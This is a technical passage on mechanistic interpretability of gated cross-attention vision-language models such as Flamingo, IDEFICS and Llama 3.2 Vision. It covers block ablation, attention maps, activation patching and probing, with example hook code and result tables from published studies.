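### Removing blocks compared with training fewer

Training a model with fewer blocks from the start also tests how many it needs. Alayrac and colleagues did this with Flamingo-3B, under the same conditions as their other ablations.

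| Blocks before | Number | COCO | VATEX | OKVQA | VQAv2 | MSVDQA | Overall | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 24 | 86.5 | 53.4 | 42.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 70.7 | 1.74 |
| Every second layer | 12 | 83.7 | 49.7 | 41.0 | 55.8 | 34.5 | 68.2 | 1.24 |
| Every fourth layer | 6 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 42.7 | 55.1 | 34.6 | 68.8 | 1.02 |
| One layer in the middle | 1 | 71.5 | 42.3 | 38.1 | 50.2 | 29.1 | 59.8 | 0.87 |

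The model with six blocks scores slightly higher than the one with 12, which is a good indication of how much these single training runs vary. A model with only one block, placed in the middle, reaches 83% of the full model's COCO score. Captioning scores are close to zero without the image, so 83% is a fair estimate of how much of the visual gain remains. The same model reaches 90% of the full VQAv2 score, but that overstates the remaining visual gain because a good part of the score can be achieved without the image.

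These results don't show which blocks a trained 24-block model relies on. When Alayrac and colleagues trained with six blocks, those six learned to do everything. In the 24-block model, the work may be spread over all of them, and closing 18 pairs of gates could well bring the score far below 68.8. Conversely, even if removing one block from a trained model sharply lowers its score, the design may not need a block at that depth, because a model trained without it might score almost as well.

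Training models with different numbers of blocks and switching off blocks in a trained model answer different questions, and the two are easy to confuse. The training experiments help in designing a model that uses less compute. Alayrac and colleagues relied on theirs when they put blocks before every fourth layer in Flamingo-9B and every seventh in Flamingo-80B. To explain why a particular model called a dog a cat, researchers need to switch off blocks in that model.

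Palacios and colleagues provide a second such contrast, though in models without gated blocks. They repeated LLaVA-7B's visual instruction tuning while training only layers 6 to 16 of its language model, and the model reached 98.8% of the fully tuned model's score. Training only the layers outside that range still gave 94.1%, whereas leaving only the outer blocks on in Llama gave 39.5%. The gap is much smaller in LLaVA because the experiment restricts only which weights can change, so all the layers still run and the image still reaches all of them. Readers who take the captions for the Llama results literally will mistakenly think that the 39.5% came from training the outer blocks, which would be a more surprising finding.

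Researchers are still looking for the smallest number of blocks that is enough. *ViCA* (2026) describes a model in which visual tokens bypass the self-attention and feed-forward layers and interact with the text only through cross-attention at a few selected layers. Its premise is that vision and language interact effectively in only a small subset of layers, which fits Flamingo's six-block result fairly well.

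### When later blocks compensate

If switching off block 3 barely changes the score, block 3 may be unimportant. Alternatively, block 4 may respond to the missing visual detail in its input by attending to the image differently and supplying that detail itself. This kind of compensation should be easier in a gated model than in most networks, because every later block can still attend to the visual tokens.

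Three runs on the same image and text can separate the two explanations:

1. Run the intact model and record the update of every block after block 3.
2. Close both gates of block 3 and let everything after it respond.
3. Close them again, but replace each later block's update with the one from run 1.

The loss in run 2 is what an ordinary ablation measures. In run 3 the later blocks can't change their updates in response, so the loss measures how much depended on block 3's update passing through only the frozen layers. If run 3 does much worse than run 2, the later blocks were compensating. If both losses are small, block 3 didn't matter much for that input.

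Compensation makes a block look less important than it is, while unfamiliar inputs make it look more important. The later blocks learned their queries on streams that already contained the earlier blocks' updates. If we leave on only the outer blocks of Llama, the block at position 68 receives a stream to which only two blocks have added anything, which never happened in training. It may then attend to the wrong things or add a vector that doesn't suit the stream.

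With every gate closed, the frozen language model runs under the conditions it was trained in. Partly ablated models run under conditions they were not trained in, which may explain how Llama with nine blocks can do worse than a model with none.

A success in a keep-only test is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. If the middle 11 blocks maintain the model's full performance despite the unfamiliar inputs, they are sufficient for those benchmarks. But the outer nine may be failing either because they lack the information or because they can't pass it on under these conditions. Giving the outer blocks another image's visual tokens, while the middle blocks keep the right ones, would test what the outer blocks contribute and disrupt the model less.

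### Controls worth running

To show that the middle blocks matter, we need to compare them with other sets of 11 blocks. There are 167,960 ways to choose 11 blocks from 20, but a few dozen random draws would show the usual range. Sets of 11 neighbouring blocks are a closer comparison, and there are only ten of them. Keeping every second block is also worth testing, because it is the after-training version of Flamingo's frequency experiment. If those ten blocks did as well as the middle ten, the result would reflect how many blocks the model needs, not where they are.

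If removing blocks also lowers scores on questions that need no image, the damage goes beyond vision. For Llama 3.2 Vision, the prompt for these questions should include an irrelevant image, because the gated blocks don't run without one and removing them then can't change the score. IDEFICS and OpenFlamingo don't need the added image.

When a block is switched off, a multiple-choice score can drop sharply because the model writes a sentence where the benchmark expects a letter. Counting the replies that match no option shows whether this happened. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each option avoids the problem and also reveals shifts too small to change the answer.

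To find blocks that do harm, the test set has to include questions the model got wrong. Zhang and colleagues analyzed only questions that each model had answered correctly. That is sensible for tracing how a model reaches a right answer, but an ablation can never raise accuracy on such a set, so the 108.5 in the Llama results could not have appeared. Such a set also exaggerates losses somewhat, because it includes lucky guesses that any disturbance is likely to undo.

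## Reading the attention inside the blocks

Switching blocks off shows which ones a model needs, while the attention weights inside a block show which visual tokens it draws on at each word. It is easy to read too much into these weights, because a visual token often doesn't correspond to a specific place in the image, and a large weight can accompany a tiny update to the language model's hidden state.

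### What a map contains

A *cross-attention map* is the table of weights βᵢⱼ for one head of one block, with a row for each text position and a column for each visual token. With one image in the prompt, IDEFICS-9B produces 256 of these tables (8 blocks with 32 heads each), each with 64 columns. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B also produces 256, but each has 1,601 to 6,404 columns, depending on the image.

In a gated cross-attention block, each word's attention weights sum to 1 over the image alone. In LLaVA-style models, a word divides its attention between the image and the rest of the text, so the share that goes to the image is informative. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) reports "visual heads" in such models that reliably focus on image tokens. *Attention-driven GUI Grounding* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the heads that give the image the most total attention,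 chosen separately for each word. This total can't be used to distinguish useful heads from useless ones in a gated block, because it is always 1.

Readers can also easily look at the wrong row. The attention that helped to produce "dog" is one row before the row for "dog", which comes from a stream that already contains "dog" and is used to predict the next word. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found both kinds of attention in a German-to-English translation model. Its early cross-attention layers focused on the source word that matched the word just read, and its later ones on the source word that matched the word about to be written.

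### Getting the weights out

Fast attention code computes the softmax in pieces and never stores the full table of attention weights. In *Extracting attention maps*, on a Hugging Face forum, roeehendel reports that a model using PyTorch's built-in fast attention function can't return these weights. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* documents the `attn_implementation` argument, which selects the attention code to run. The "eager" option keeps the table.

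In IDEFICS the weights still need a hook, because the library's own option covers only self-attention. In recent versions, the second item of the cross-attention module's output holds them:

```python
model = IdeficsForVisionText2Text.from_pretrained(
    "HuggingFaceM4/idefics-9b", attn_implementation="eager")
maps = {}

def keep_map(i):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        maps[i] = output[1].detach().float().cpu()
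    return hook

for i, block in enumerate(model.model.gated_cross_attn_layers):
    block.cross_attn.register_forward_hook(keep_map(i))
```

If `output[1]` is `None`, a fast version of attention is still running. Text before the first image gets uniform weights in these maps even though the code discards the output, so those rows should be removed. The same hook works on Llama's `cross_attn` modules, but the attention weights for a 500-token prompt with a large image take up about 1.6 GB in 16-bit precision and twice that in 32-bit.

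OpenFlamingo computes its weights openly but doesn't return them. Hooks on the `to_q` and `to_kv` layers provide enough to recompute them:

```python
def attention_map(q, kv, heads=8):
    k, _ = kv.chunk(2, dim=-1)
    q = q.unflatten(-1, (heads, -1)).transpose(-3, -2)
    k = k.unflatten(-1, (heads, -1)).transpose(-3, -2)
    return (q @ k.mT / q.shape[-1] ** 0.5).softmax(-1)
```

This works for a gated block at positions after the image in a single-image prompt, and for each layer of the resampler.

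### From visual tokens to places in the picture

In Flamingo, OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, the columns of a map are resampler outputs. Column 17 has no location, so drawing the 64 weights as an 8-by-8 grid over the photograph would be meaningless. To get from a word to the picture, we have to multiply by the resampler's own attention:

Rᵢₚ = Σⱼ βᵢⱼ Aⱼₚ

where Aⱼₚ is the weight that visual token j gave to patch p. Here is a case with two visual tokens and three patches. The last column is there because, as Alayrac and colleagues describe, the resampler's queries attend to each other as well as to the image.

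| | Weight from the word | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Resampler queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual token 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Visual token 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Product | | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

For patch 1 the sum is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42, about two thirds of the total weight that reaches the patches.

This product uses one resampler layer, and there are six. By the last layer, each query vector already contains what it gathered from the patches in the first five, and the residual connection carries that forward. The 0.36 in the last column therefore also leads back to the image, by a route the product leaves out. *Attention rollout*, an older method for combining layers, can include it. If Pₗ is the estimated map from queries to patches after layer l, and P₀ = 0,

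Pₗ = ½ (Pₗ₋₁ + Aₗ(patches) + Aₗ(queries) Pₗ₋₁)

The ½ reflects a conventional assumption that each layer's attention adds as much to a query vector as the vector already contained. Rollout still ignores the feed-forward sublayers and the lengths of the value vectors. It also treats a patch feature as if it described only that patch, although the vision encoder has already mixed in information from the rest of the image.

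The multiplied attention can work well. Xu and colleagues tested it on MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which compresses image patches through cross-attention and puts the result in the text sequence. When the task was to find pieces of text in website screenshots, the coordinates the model wrote out were correct 48.1% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the multiplied attention. On a second benchmark, the multiplied attention found only about 29% of icons. These results depended on choosing heads by their total attention to the image, which isn't possible in a gated model. A plain average over all heads could point to the wrong element.

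*DeCo* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) computed a similar product for the Q-Former, another compressor with learned queries, using gradients to combine heads and layers. In its example images, many of the 64 tokens were near copies of each other. Two of them, for instance, attended to the same corner of a remote control. If a Perceiver Resampler does this too, a word may split its attention between duplicates so that neither looks important. Multiplying through to the patches adds the split attention back together.

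Llama 3.2 Vision needs no such multiplication because its keys are projected from the vision encoder's output, which has one vector per patch. The 1,601 columns correspond to 1,600 patches and one summary vector, and 6,404 columns cover four tiles, so the map can be overlaid directly on the image. A peak on a patch of sky still doesn't prove that the block used the sky, because that patch's vector may contain information from other parts of the image.

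### Trimming Llama's visual tokens

*Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* contains the most detailed published analysis of attention in a gated model, done as part of an effort to make the model more efficient. Lee, Song and colleagues gave the 11B instruct model a 384×384 image and summed the attention weights at the first gated block over all heads and text positions. A small share of the visual tokens received most of the attention. Plots of the weights summed over heads only, block by block, show vertical stripes, meaning that most words attend to the same visual tokens. The stripes stay in nearly the same places from one block to the next.

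The evidence for this stability comes from plots for one image, cut to 400 text and image positions for legibility. There is no measure of how much the favoured tokens overlap between blocks. The trimming results test the idea less directly, but on far more images.

The trimming rule uses only the first gated block. For each head, it adds up the weight each visual token receives from all positions in the prompt and marks the top fraction K of tokens. It keeps every token that at least one head marked and discards the rest from all later blocks. The fraction kept is therefore larger than K and varies with the image and question.

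| K | Tokens kept | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 100% | 72.6 | 1685.9 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| 0.25 | 62 to 73% | 72.3 | 1687.3 | 47.3 | 88.1 |
| 0.20 | 47 to 62% | 72.1 | 1682.8 | 47.3 | 87.3 |
| 0.15 | 37 to 49% | 71.4 | 1669.1 | 45.3 | 88.3 |
| 0.10 | 27 to 35% | 69.8 | 1675.8 | 39.3 | 84.9 |
| 0.05 | 14 to 21% | 62.3 | 1586.1 | 33.0 | 83.5 |

At K = 0.15, trimming removes more than half the tokens and barely changes the scores. At the same setting, the 90B model keeps 46 to 52% of its tokens, loses at most 0.9 points on SEED-Bench, and gains on MME. With further trimming, scores fall first on MMVP, which tests details that CLIP-style encoders tend to miss.

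The time saved before the first output token depends heavily on batch size. With about half the tokens left, the 11B model's language part takes 91.2 ms instead of 95.1 ms for a single prompt, a saving of 4%. For a batch of 32 prompts, the saving is 20%, or 26% with about 40% of the tokens left.

The share of tokens kept also shows how much the heads' selections overlap. If 32 heads each selected 5% of the tokens independently, together they would keep about 81%, whereas they would keep only 5% if they all selected the same ones. The actual figure is 14 to 21%, so the selections overlap far more than they would by chance, but they aren't identical.

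How much of this is due to attention, and how much to the image simply having more patches than the model needs? Lee and colleagues ran two controls that keep half the tokens:

| Tokens kept | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By attention (41 to 49%) | 71.4 | 1669.1 | 47.3 | 88.3 |
| Every second token | 71.8 | 1627.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 |
| Random half | 67.0 | 1537.1 | 44.7 | 83.2 |

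Keeping every second token, regardless of attention, works surprisingly well. It is slightly ahead of ranking by attention on SEED-Bench (with more tokens), close to it on MMVP, and clearly behind on the other two benchmarks. Neighbouring patches seem redundant enough that much of the saving is possible without an attention map. Ranking by attention still helps, particularly with the open-ended answers of LLaVA-Bench.

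The experiment provides limited evidence about the blocks for two reasons. The first gated block still attends to the whole image, so information from the trimmed tokens can reach the text through that block only. The rule also removes the tokens that receive the least attention, so removing them reveals little about the tokens that receive the most.

### Weight times value times gate

A block computes its attention weights before it applies the gate, so a map looks the same whether the gate value is 0.8 or 0.008. The weights also leave out the length of the vectors they multiply. For one text position in one head, with invented numbers:

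| Visual token | Attention weight | Length of projected value | Contribution, gate 0.5 | Contribution, gate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

Token 1 gets 80% of the attention and adds the least.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT, a text model, gives its separator token large attention weights but short projected value vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length is −0.69 for that token and −0.06 for ordinary words. They see this as a way for a head to add almost nothing even though its weights must sum to one. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, vectors with low attention can also be much longer than the rest.

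The stripes in Llama could therefore mark the informative parts of the picture, or they could mark tokens that have short value vectors and receive surplus attention. Running the same prompt with unrelated photographs would help to distinguish these explanations. If the same columns get the most attention every time, the pattern depends on position rather than on what the picture shows.

A better quantity than the weight is the vector that visual token j adds at text position i:

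cᵢⱼ = tanh(α_attn) · Σₕ βᵢⱼʰ W_Oʰ W_Vʰ vⱼ

with h running over heads. Its length divided by ‖xᵢ‖ is on the same scale as the relative update size, so it can be compared across blocks. The sum over heads has to come before the length, because heads can cancel. In IDEFICS:

```python
def contributions(block, weights, visual):
    attn = block.cross_attn
    v = attn.v_proj(visual).unflatten(-1, (attn.num_heads, -1))
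    w = attn.o_proj.weight.unflatten(1, (attn.num_heads, -1))
    u = torch.einsum("bjhd,shd->bhjs", v, w)
    u = u * block.alpha_cross_attn.tanh()
    return torch.einsum("bhij,bhjs->bijs", weights, u)
```

The result, summed over the visual tokens, should match the block's attention update. The weights need to be on the same device and in the same precision as the model.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the ungated version on their translation model's cross-attention, where they could check the results against human word alignments. Choosing the source word with the longest contribution vector instead of the largest weight lowered the error rate in the best layer from 29.8 to 25.0, though the plain weights had already found most of the alignments.

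Even this measure can mislead when all the values are alike. If every visual token had the same large projected value, the measure would assign large contributions to heavily weighted tokens, yet the block would add the same vector however it distributed its attention. Subtracting the average visual token over many images from every vⱼ before the calculation avoids this problem. Because the attention weights sum to one, the subtraction removes the same fixed vector from the update at every word and leaves the part that depends on the image and on where the head attends.

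### Removing the tokens

To test whether the model uses these contributions, we can remove the visual tokens with the largest attention weights in one run, those with the largest contributions in another, and random ones in a third, removing the same number each time, and compare the losses. The trimming study did not include the run that removes the tokens with the largest weights for Llama.

Replacing a token's value with its average is again safer than masking the token, because masking redistributes its attention weight to the other tokens. Both tests are worth running for a token with a large weight and a short value vector, like the first one in the table above. If masking causes damage and replacement doesn't, the token was keeping the update small.

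### Results for individual heads

Nobody appears to have published a head-by-head study of a gated vision-language model. In 2025, Lin and colleagues described the mechanistic analysis of cross-attention in generative vision-language models as an open area.

Studies of other designs give some idea of what to expect. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* finds that removing heads one at a time isn't enough to identify the ones that matter, and that a few heads in the middle to late layers carry image information across many different examples. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) removes the top vision heads in groups. Removing 5, 10 and 20 heads lowered the share of captions that a vision-language model judged accurate from 83% to 81%, 78% and 66%. Accuracy on questions went from 68% to 72%, 72% and 68%. The paper concludes that removing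 these heads makes outputs less accurate, but its figures support that only for captions.

This would be easier to do in a gated model. OpenFlamingo-9B has only 64 cross-attention heads, and setting one head's slice of W_O to zero removes all of that head's effect on the text. One GPU could run all 64 single removals and all 2,016 pairs if the answers are short. Removing pairs would catch the simplest case of redundancy. The figures from *Process then Retrieve* are a good reason to score captions and questions separately.

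## Following visual information after it enters

An attention map shows which visual tokens a word draws on, but not how that information reaches the last text position, where the model predicts the answer.

### Two routes to the last position

If the input is a photo of a dog followed by "What animal is this? Answer:", visual information can reach the last position by two routes. On the *direct route*, the last position attends to the visual tokens in one or more gated blocks. On the *text-mediated route*, an earlier word such as "animal" attends to them, and the frozen self-attention layers carry the result to the last position. Both routes can be active at once.

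The distinction comes from *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026), which examines models that put visual tokens in the text sequence. In those models, the language model's own layers also process the image positions, so a late layer can take in visual information that many language layers have already transformed. In a gated model, the direct route supplies only the output of the vision encoder and resampler, so findings about the direct route may not carry over.

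In a long answer, each generated word is the last position when the model processes it, and it can attend to the image again. *What's in the Image?* (2024) separates the question's use of the image from the generated words' use of it by blocking attention to the image from the question, the generated words, or both. The models it tests have no gated blocks, but switching off cross-attention at the same positions in a gated model has the same effect.

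When a prompt contains several images, the per-image mask lets each text token cross-attend only to the most recent image before it. Information about earlier images can reach the last position only through self-attention to earlier text tokens.

### Separating the routes

Three interventions help. We can switch off cross-attention at chosen text positions, stop later positions from attending to chosen earlier ones, or copy residual-stream vectors from a run with a different image. The last of these is *activation patching*. In IDEFICS:

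```python
def silence(positions):              # hook for block.cross_attn
    def hook(module, args, output):
        a = output[0].clone()
        a[:, positions] = 0
        return (a, *output[1:])
    return hook

def unread(sources, readers):        # pre-hook for layer.self_attn
    rows = torch.tensor(readers)[:, None]
    def pre(module, args, kwargs):
        m = kwargs["attention_mask"].clone()
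        m[:, :, rows, sources] = torch.finfo(m.dtype).min
        return args, {**kwargs, "attention_mask": m}
    return pre

def patch(other, positions):         # hook for a language-model layer
    def hook(module, args, output):
        h = (output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output).clone()
        h[:, positions] = other[:, positions].to(h)
        return (h, *output[1:]) if isinstance(output, tuple) else h
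    return hook
```

The pre-hook needs `with_kwargs=True`, and the model needs "eager" attention so that there is a mask to edit.

Blocking self-attention is the crudest of the three. If the last position can't attend to "What animal is this?", it loses the question as well as the visual information about the dog. Patching avoids this because both runs contain the same text, so the copied vectors differ from the ones they replace only in what came from the image.

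In a gated model, later cross-attention blocks can undo a patch. Suppose we copy the vectors for the question words from a run with a horse photo into the run with the dog photo, after layer 12. The next gated block then attends to the dog photo from those positions and adds information about the dog back. Patching those positions after every layer from 12 on fixes this, and the result measures how much the rest of the network still takes from them after layer 12.

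Salazar and colleagues measure the effect of a patch with a restoration score:

restoration = (P_patched − P_original) / (P_other − P_original)

Each P is the probability of the other image's answer, here "horse". If that probability is 0.02 with the dog photo, 0.90 with the horse photo and 0.46 after the patch, the score is (0.46 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.5. They use only pairs of images for which the model answers both questions correctly, and they clip the score to the range from 0 to 1.

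For a single image, a gated model permits a simpler test. The visual tokens stay outside the text, so different words can attend to different pictures in the same run. IDEFICS accepts an `image_attention_mask` that lists which images each text position may use. We can supply both photos and write the mask by hand:

```python
mask = torch.zeros(1, n_text, 2, dtype=torch.long)
mask[:, start:-1, 0] = 1     # question words: dog photo
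mask[:, -1, 1] = 1           # last position: horse photo
```

Here `start` is the position of the image marker. An answer of "horse" means the direct route dominates for this question, and "dog" means the text-mediated route does. Repeating the run with the photos exchanged controls for a general preference by the model for one animal. Every position still receives an update of normal size, so this method should disturb the model less than switching blocks off.

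### A question about two pictures

Suppose the prompt is a photo of a dog, "This is photo A.", a photo of a cat, and "This is photo B. Which animal is in photo A? Answer:". In a second run, photo A shows a horse and everything else stays the same. I'll call the text between the photos (including any markers) "caption A" and the text after the second photo (excluding the last position) "the question".

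The first test turns off cross-attention at caption A in every block. Nothing about photo A can then enter the text, so the dog run and the horse run should give identical logits. If they don't, the code is leaking information between images. The share of these prompts on which the model still names the right animal is the baseline accuracy for this kind of question.

The next test is to switch off cross-attention at the last position only. This removes no information about photo A, because that position could attend to the cat but never to photo A. If "dog" becomes less likely, the prediction depended on some other part of the update. If it becomes more likely, information about the cat was lowering its probability.

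Patching from the horse run then shows the path. The restoration scores below are invented, and show two clear-cut patterns after layers 4, 16 and 28 of a 32-layer model:

| Positions patched | Relayed by the question (4 / 16 / 28) | Straight from caption A (4 / 16 / 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Caption A, from that layer on | 1.0 / 0.1 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 0.0 |
| Question, from that layer on | 0.9 / 0.9 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
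| Last position, at that layer only | 0.0 / 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 1.0 |

In the first pattern, the question words have collected most of the information from caption A by layer 16, and the last position gets it from them before layer 28. In the second, the question words are not involved. The last position has to be patched at a single layer, because patching it through the top layer would reproduce the horse run's answer.

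A third outcome is that no patch at caption A changes the answer, even one applied from the first layer on. The model then isn't using photo A. It may output "cat" in both runs because it describes the picture that its last position can attend to.

### Do earlier pictures in a prompt matter?

This question arises for every few-shot prompt, where the worked examples come with pictures of their own. The closest experiment is the one in which Alayrac and colleagues retrained Flamingo-3B without hiding the earlier images. The results for each benchmark are:

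| Text attends to | COCO | VATEX | OKVQA | VQAv2 | MSVDQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 86.5 | 53.4 | 42.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 70.7 |
| All previous images | 70.0 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 52.0 | 32.1 | 63.5 |

COCO captioning loses 16.5 points and OKVQA only 1.2. This fits the paper's tentative explanation that the model confuses the pictures, since describing the wrong one would lower scores more in captioning than on questions that depend on outside knowledge. But the comparison doesn't show that the masked model uses earlier images, because a model that ignored them completely could also beat one that confuses them.

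The largest Flamingo's COCO score rises with more examples, from 84.3 with none to 103.2 with four and 113.8 with 32. But each example also adds a caption, and the model can learn the expected style and length from captions alone. The "zero-shot" prompt already contains two examples with their images left out, so going from zero to four examples adds both text and images.

Alayrac and colleagues also gained more than 9 points on ImageNet classification by picking the 16 examples whose images most resembled the test image, instead of 16 random ones from a pool of 5,000. Similar pictures usually have the same label, so this selection tends to put the correct answer into the prompt as text, where the model can copy it without any information from the example pictures. The gain therefore doesn't by itself show that the model compares pictures.

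A proper test of whether OpenFlamingo or IDEFICS uses its example images is to replace only those images with unrelated ones, keeping all the text and the test image. If the answer probabilities stay the same, the model isn't using the example images. Measuring accuracy alone isn't enough, because the swap may correct as many answers as it spoils.

A change in the probabilities shows that example images influence the answer, but not that the model has learned from the pairing of image and label. To test the pairing, we'd shuffle the images among the examples, so that the prompt contains the same pictures and labels in the wrong combinations. If shuffling the images does as much damage as replacing them with unrelated ones, the pairing matters.

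### Evidence on which route models take

Studies of models without gated blocks at first seemed to disagree. In LLaVA models, Zhang and colleagues found that general visual information moves to the question tokens in the lower layers, details of the relevant objects follow in the middle layers, and the result moves from there to the last position in the higher layers. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that LLaVA 1.5's performance drops noticeably when the last position can't attend to an object's visual tokens in the middle to late layers, which suggests that information moves directly from those tokens to the last position.

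Salazar and colleagues suggest that both are right, for different tasks. They patched the text positions of Qwen3-VL-4B at every layer with vectors from a run with another image, so that the text and the image positions supported different answers. Then they counted which answer the model gave:

| Task | Images | Pairs | Followed the text | Followed the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | Synthetic | 200 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
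| Name the object | Natural | 61 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Relation between two objects | Synthetic | 200 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Relation between two objects | Natural | 959 | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Position in the picture | Synthetic | 200 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Position in the picture | Natural | 1,770 | 89.9% | 10.1% |

The model recognizes objects through the direct route and spatial relations through the text-mediated one. The route for an object's position depends on the pictures. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered photo the model may first have to find the object. When the prompt listed the possible answers, object recognition shifted towards the text-mediated route, with little change in accuracy.

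They also found that when they disrupted the direct route, the model could still answer correctly by using the text-mediated one, much as later blocks can compensate for one that is switched off. The same caution should apply to the routes in gated models, although Salazar and colleagues tested none. The split-image mask avoids part of the problem because it leaves both routes open and makes them carry conflicting information.

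### Llama 3.2 Vision

*Tracing Information Flow in LLaMA Vision* (Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages in how Llama 3.2 Vision processes three question-answering benchmarks. The model interprets the question, combines it with the image in the early to middle layers, reasons about the task, and predicts the answer. With questions about documents, it combines the question and image later, after it has processed the question's meaning.

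Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, extend the analysis to long answers. They cover LLaVA 1.5 13B, Qwen 2.5-VL 7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, but only the Llama model has gated cross-attention. They block attention between chosen groups of positions in a window of nine layers and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. For an answer of L tokens with total probability p before and p̂ after the intervention, the change is

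Δ = 100 · (p̂^(1/L) − p^(1/L)) / p^(1/L)

The L-th root matters because the chart answers average 125 tokens. If every token in an answer of that length becomes 5% less likely, the probability of the whole answer falls by 99.8%, while Δ is −5%.

In Llama, blocking the image from the earlier text positions has a large effect from the first cross-attention layers on. In captioning, blocking it from the last position also has a substantial effect, which stays steady through the later layers, so both routes appear to be active. For charts, Saporita and colleagues supplied the model's written reasoning and asked only for the final answer. Blocking the image from the text then made very little difference, because the reasoning already contained the information the model needed.

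They also measured which frequent words depend most on the image reaching earlier text positions. These are some of the results for Llama:

| Benchmark | Largest falls in probability | Smallest falls in probability |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | "examine" 76.9%, "look" 69.9%, "arrange" 64.4% | "need" 2.6%, "of" 3.2%, "at" 5.2% |
| COCO | "showcasing" 79.5%, "setting" 79.2%, "features" 65.0% | "image" 0.3%, "of" 3.5%, "depicts" 4.7% |

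Saporita and colleagues conclude that the words on the left are strongly grounded in the image. That seems too strong for a word like "examine", since no chart determines whether the model writes "examine" or "look at". Any disturbance can shift probability from such a word to one of its many synonyms, whereas "of" often has no alternative. Replacing the image with a different one would test grounding better than blocking the image.

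Two details of the method affect the curves for Llama. Llama's gated layers are five positions apart in a stack of 40, so a nine-layer window centered on one of them contains only that one, while most other windows contain two. Ripples in the curves may come from this spacing. The masking also leaves some text positions with no visual token to attend to. Saporita and colleagues don't explain how their code handles that case, but the code is public and can be checked. As with attention knockout, the block may keep adding image information.

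### What a probe shows

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. If it can predict where a red square is in images it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain that information in an easily readable form. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* uses probes to find where Llama 3.2 Vision 11B loses information about points in a scatter plot.

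For each layer, the researchers trained 16 probes, one for each combination of shape and color. Each probe predicted the coordinates, on an 8-by-8 grid, of the point with its combination. They used 1,200 training images and 400 test images. In the test images, points appeared at 16 coordinate pairs that never occurred in training, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing the training pairs.

The probes reached 100% accuracy in the vision encoder. In the language model, their accuracy jumped after the first cross-attention layer and then rose gradually, but never reached 100%. Probes for the distance between two points also scored 100% in the encoder and did poorly in the language model. The paper concludes that the main bottleneck is the handoff from vision to language. The model's behavior is consistent with this conclusion. It listed coordinates correctly 91% of the time for the simplest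 plots and 20% for the most crowded ones, and supplying the true coordinates improved its results on most of the basic tasks.

The text stream can't depend on the image before the first gated block, so the jump shows that coordinates become readable from the text positions very soon after the image enters. The gap between encoder and language model is harder to interpret. The encoder probes received all 1,601 image vectors side by side, about two million numbers, with a fixed place for each patch. A probe can locate a red square just by learning which patches look red. The text positions have no such layout, so the lower accuracy there may partly reflect a less convenient format.

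A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose the stream at the last position is (2, 1) for a dog and (−2, −1) for a horse, and the later layers use only the first component. A probe on the second component separates the animals perfectly, yet that component has no effect on the answer. The scatter plots are a real example, since the correct coordinates are readable from the vision encoder even when the model's answer is wrong.

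To test for use, we can patch only the direction that the probe reads. If w is that direction, x the stream in the current run and x̃ the stream in the other run, then

x′ = x + (w · (x̃ − x) / ‖w‖²) w

In the example, w is (0, 1), so x′ is (2, −1). The probe's output is now "horse", but the model's answer is still "dog". If the model's answer had changed too, we'd have evidence that it uses this direction. The paper's patching experiments replace vectors inside the vision encoder, so they don't test whether the language model uses what the probes found in its residual stream.

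### Comparing a picture with its caption

Another way to study the stream is to ask whether an image leaves the model in a similar state to a description of it. Palacios and colleagues gave models the same question twice, once with an image and once with a caption in its place, and recorded the vector at the last position. For each question i, they found its nearest neighbor among the image versions and looked up that neighbor's rank, rᵢ, among the caption versions. With N questions, the *information imbalance* is

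Δ(image → text) = (2 / N²) · Σᵢ rᵢ

If the two sets of vectors are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. If they have the same neighbors, Δ is close to 0. With 3,000 questions and an average rank of 150, Δ is 0.1.

The two versions match best in the middle layers, around 16 to 22 in OneVision-4B, 8 to 13 in InternVL2-8B, and 6 to 13 in LLaVA-7B. All three models put visual tokens in the text sequence, so their layer ranges can't be assumed to apply to Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, the gated model in the same study.

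Meta reports leaving the language model's weights unchanged, so if an image and its caption produced matching states in a gated model, the gated blocks would have learned to put the residual stream into states that the text model already reached when it processed a caption. In LLaVA, a match could also arise because visual training changed how the model represents both images and captions.

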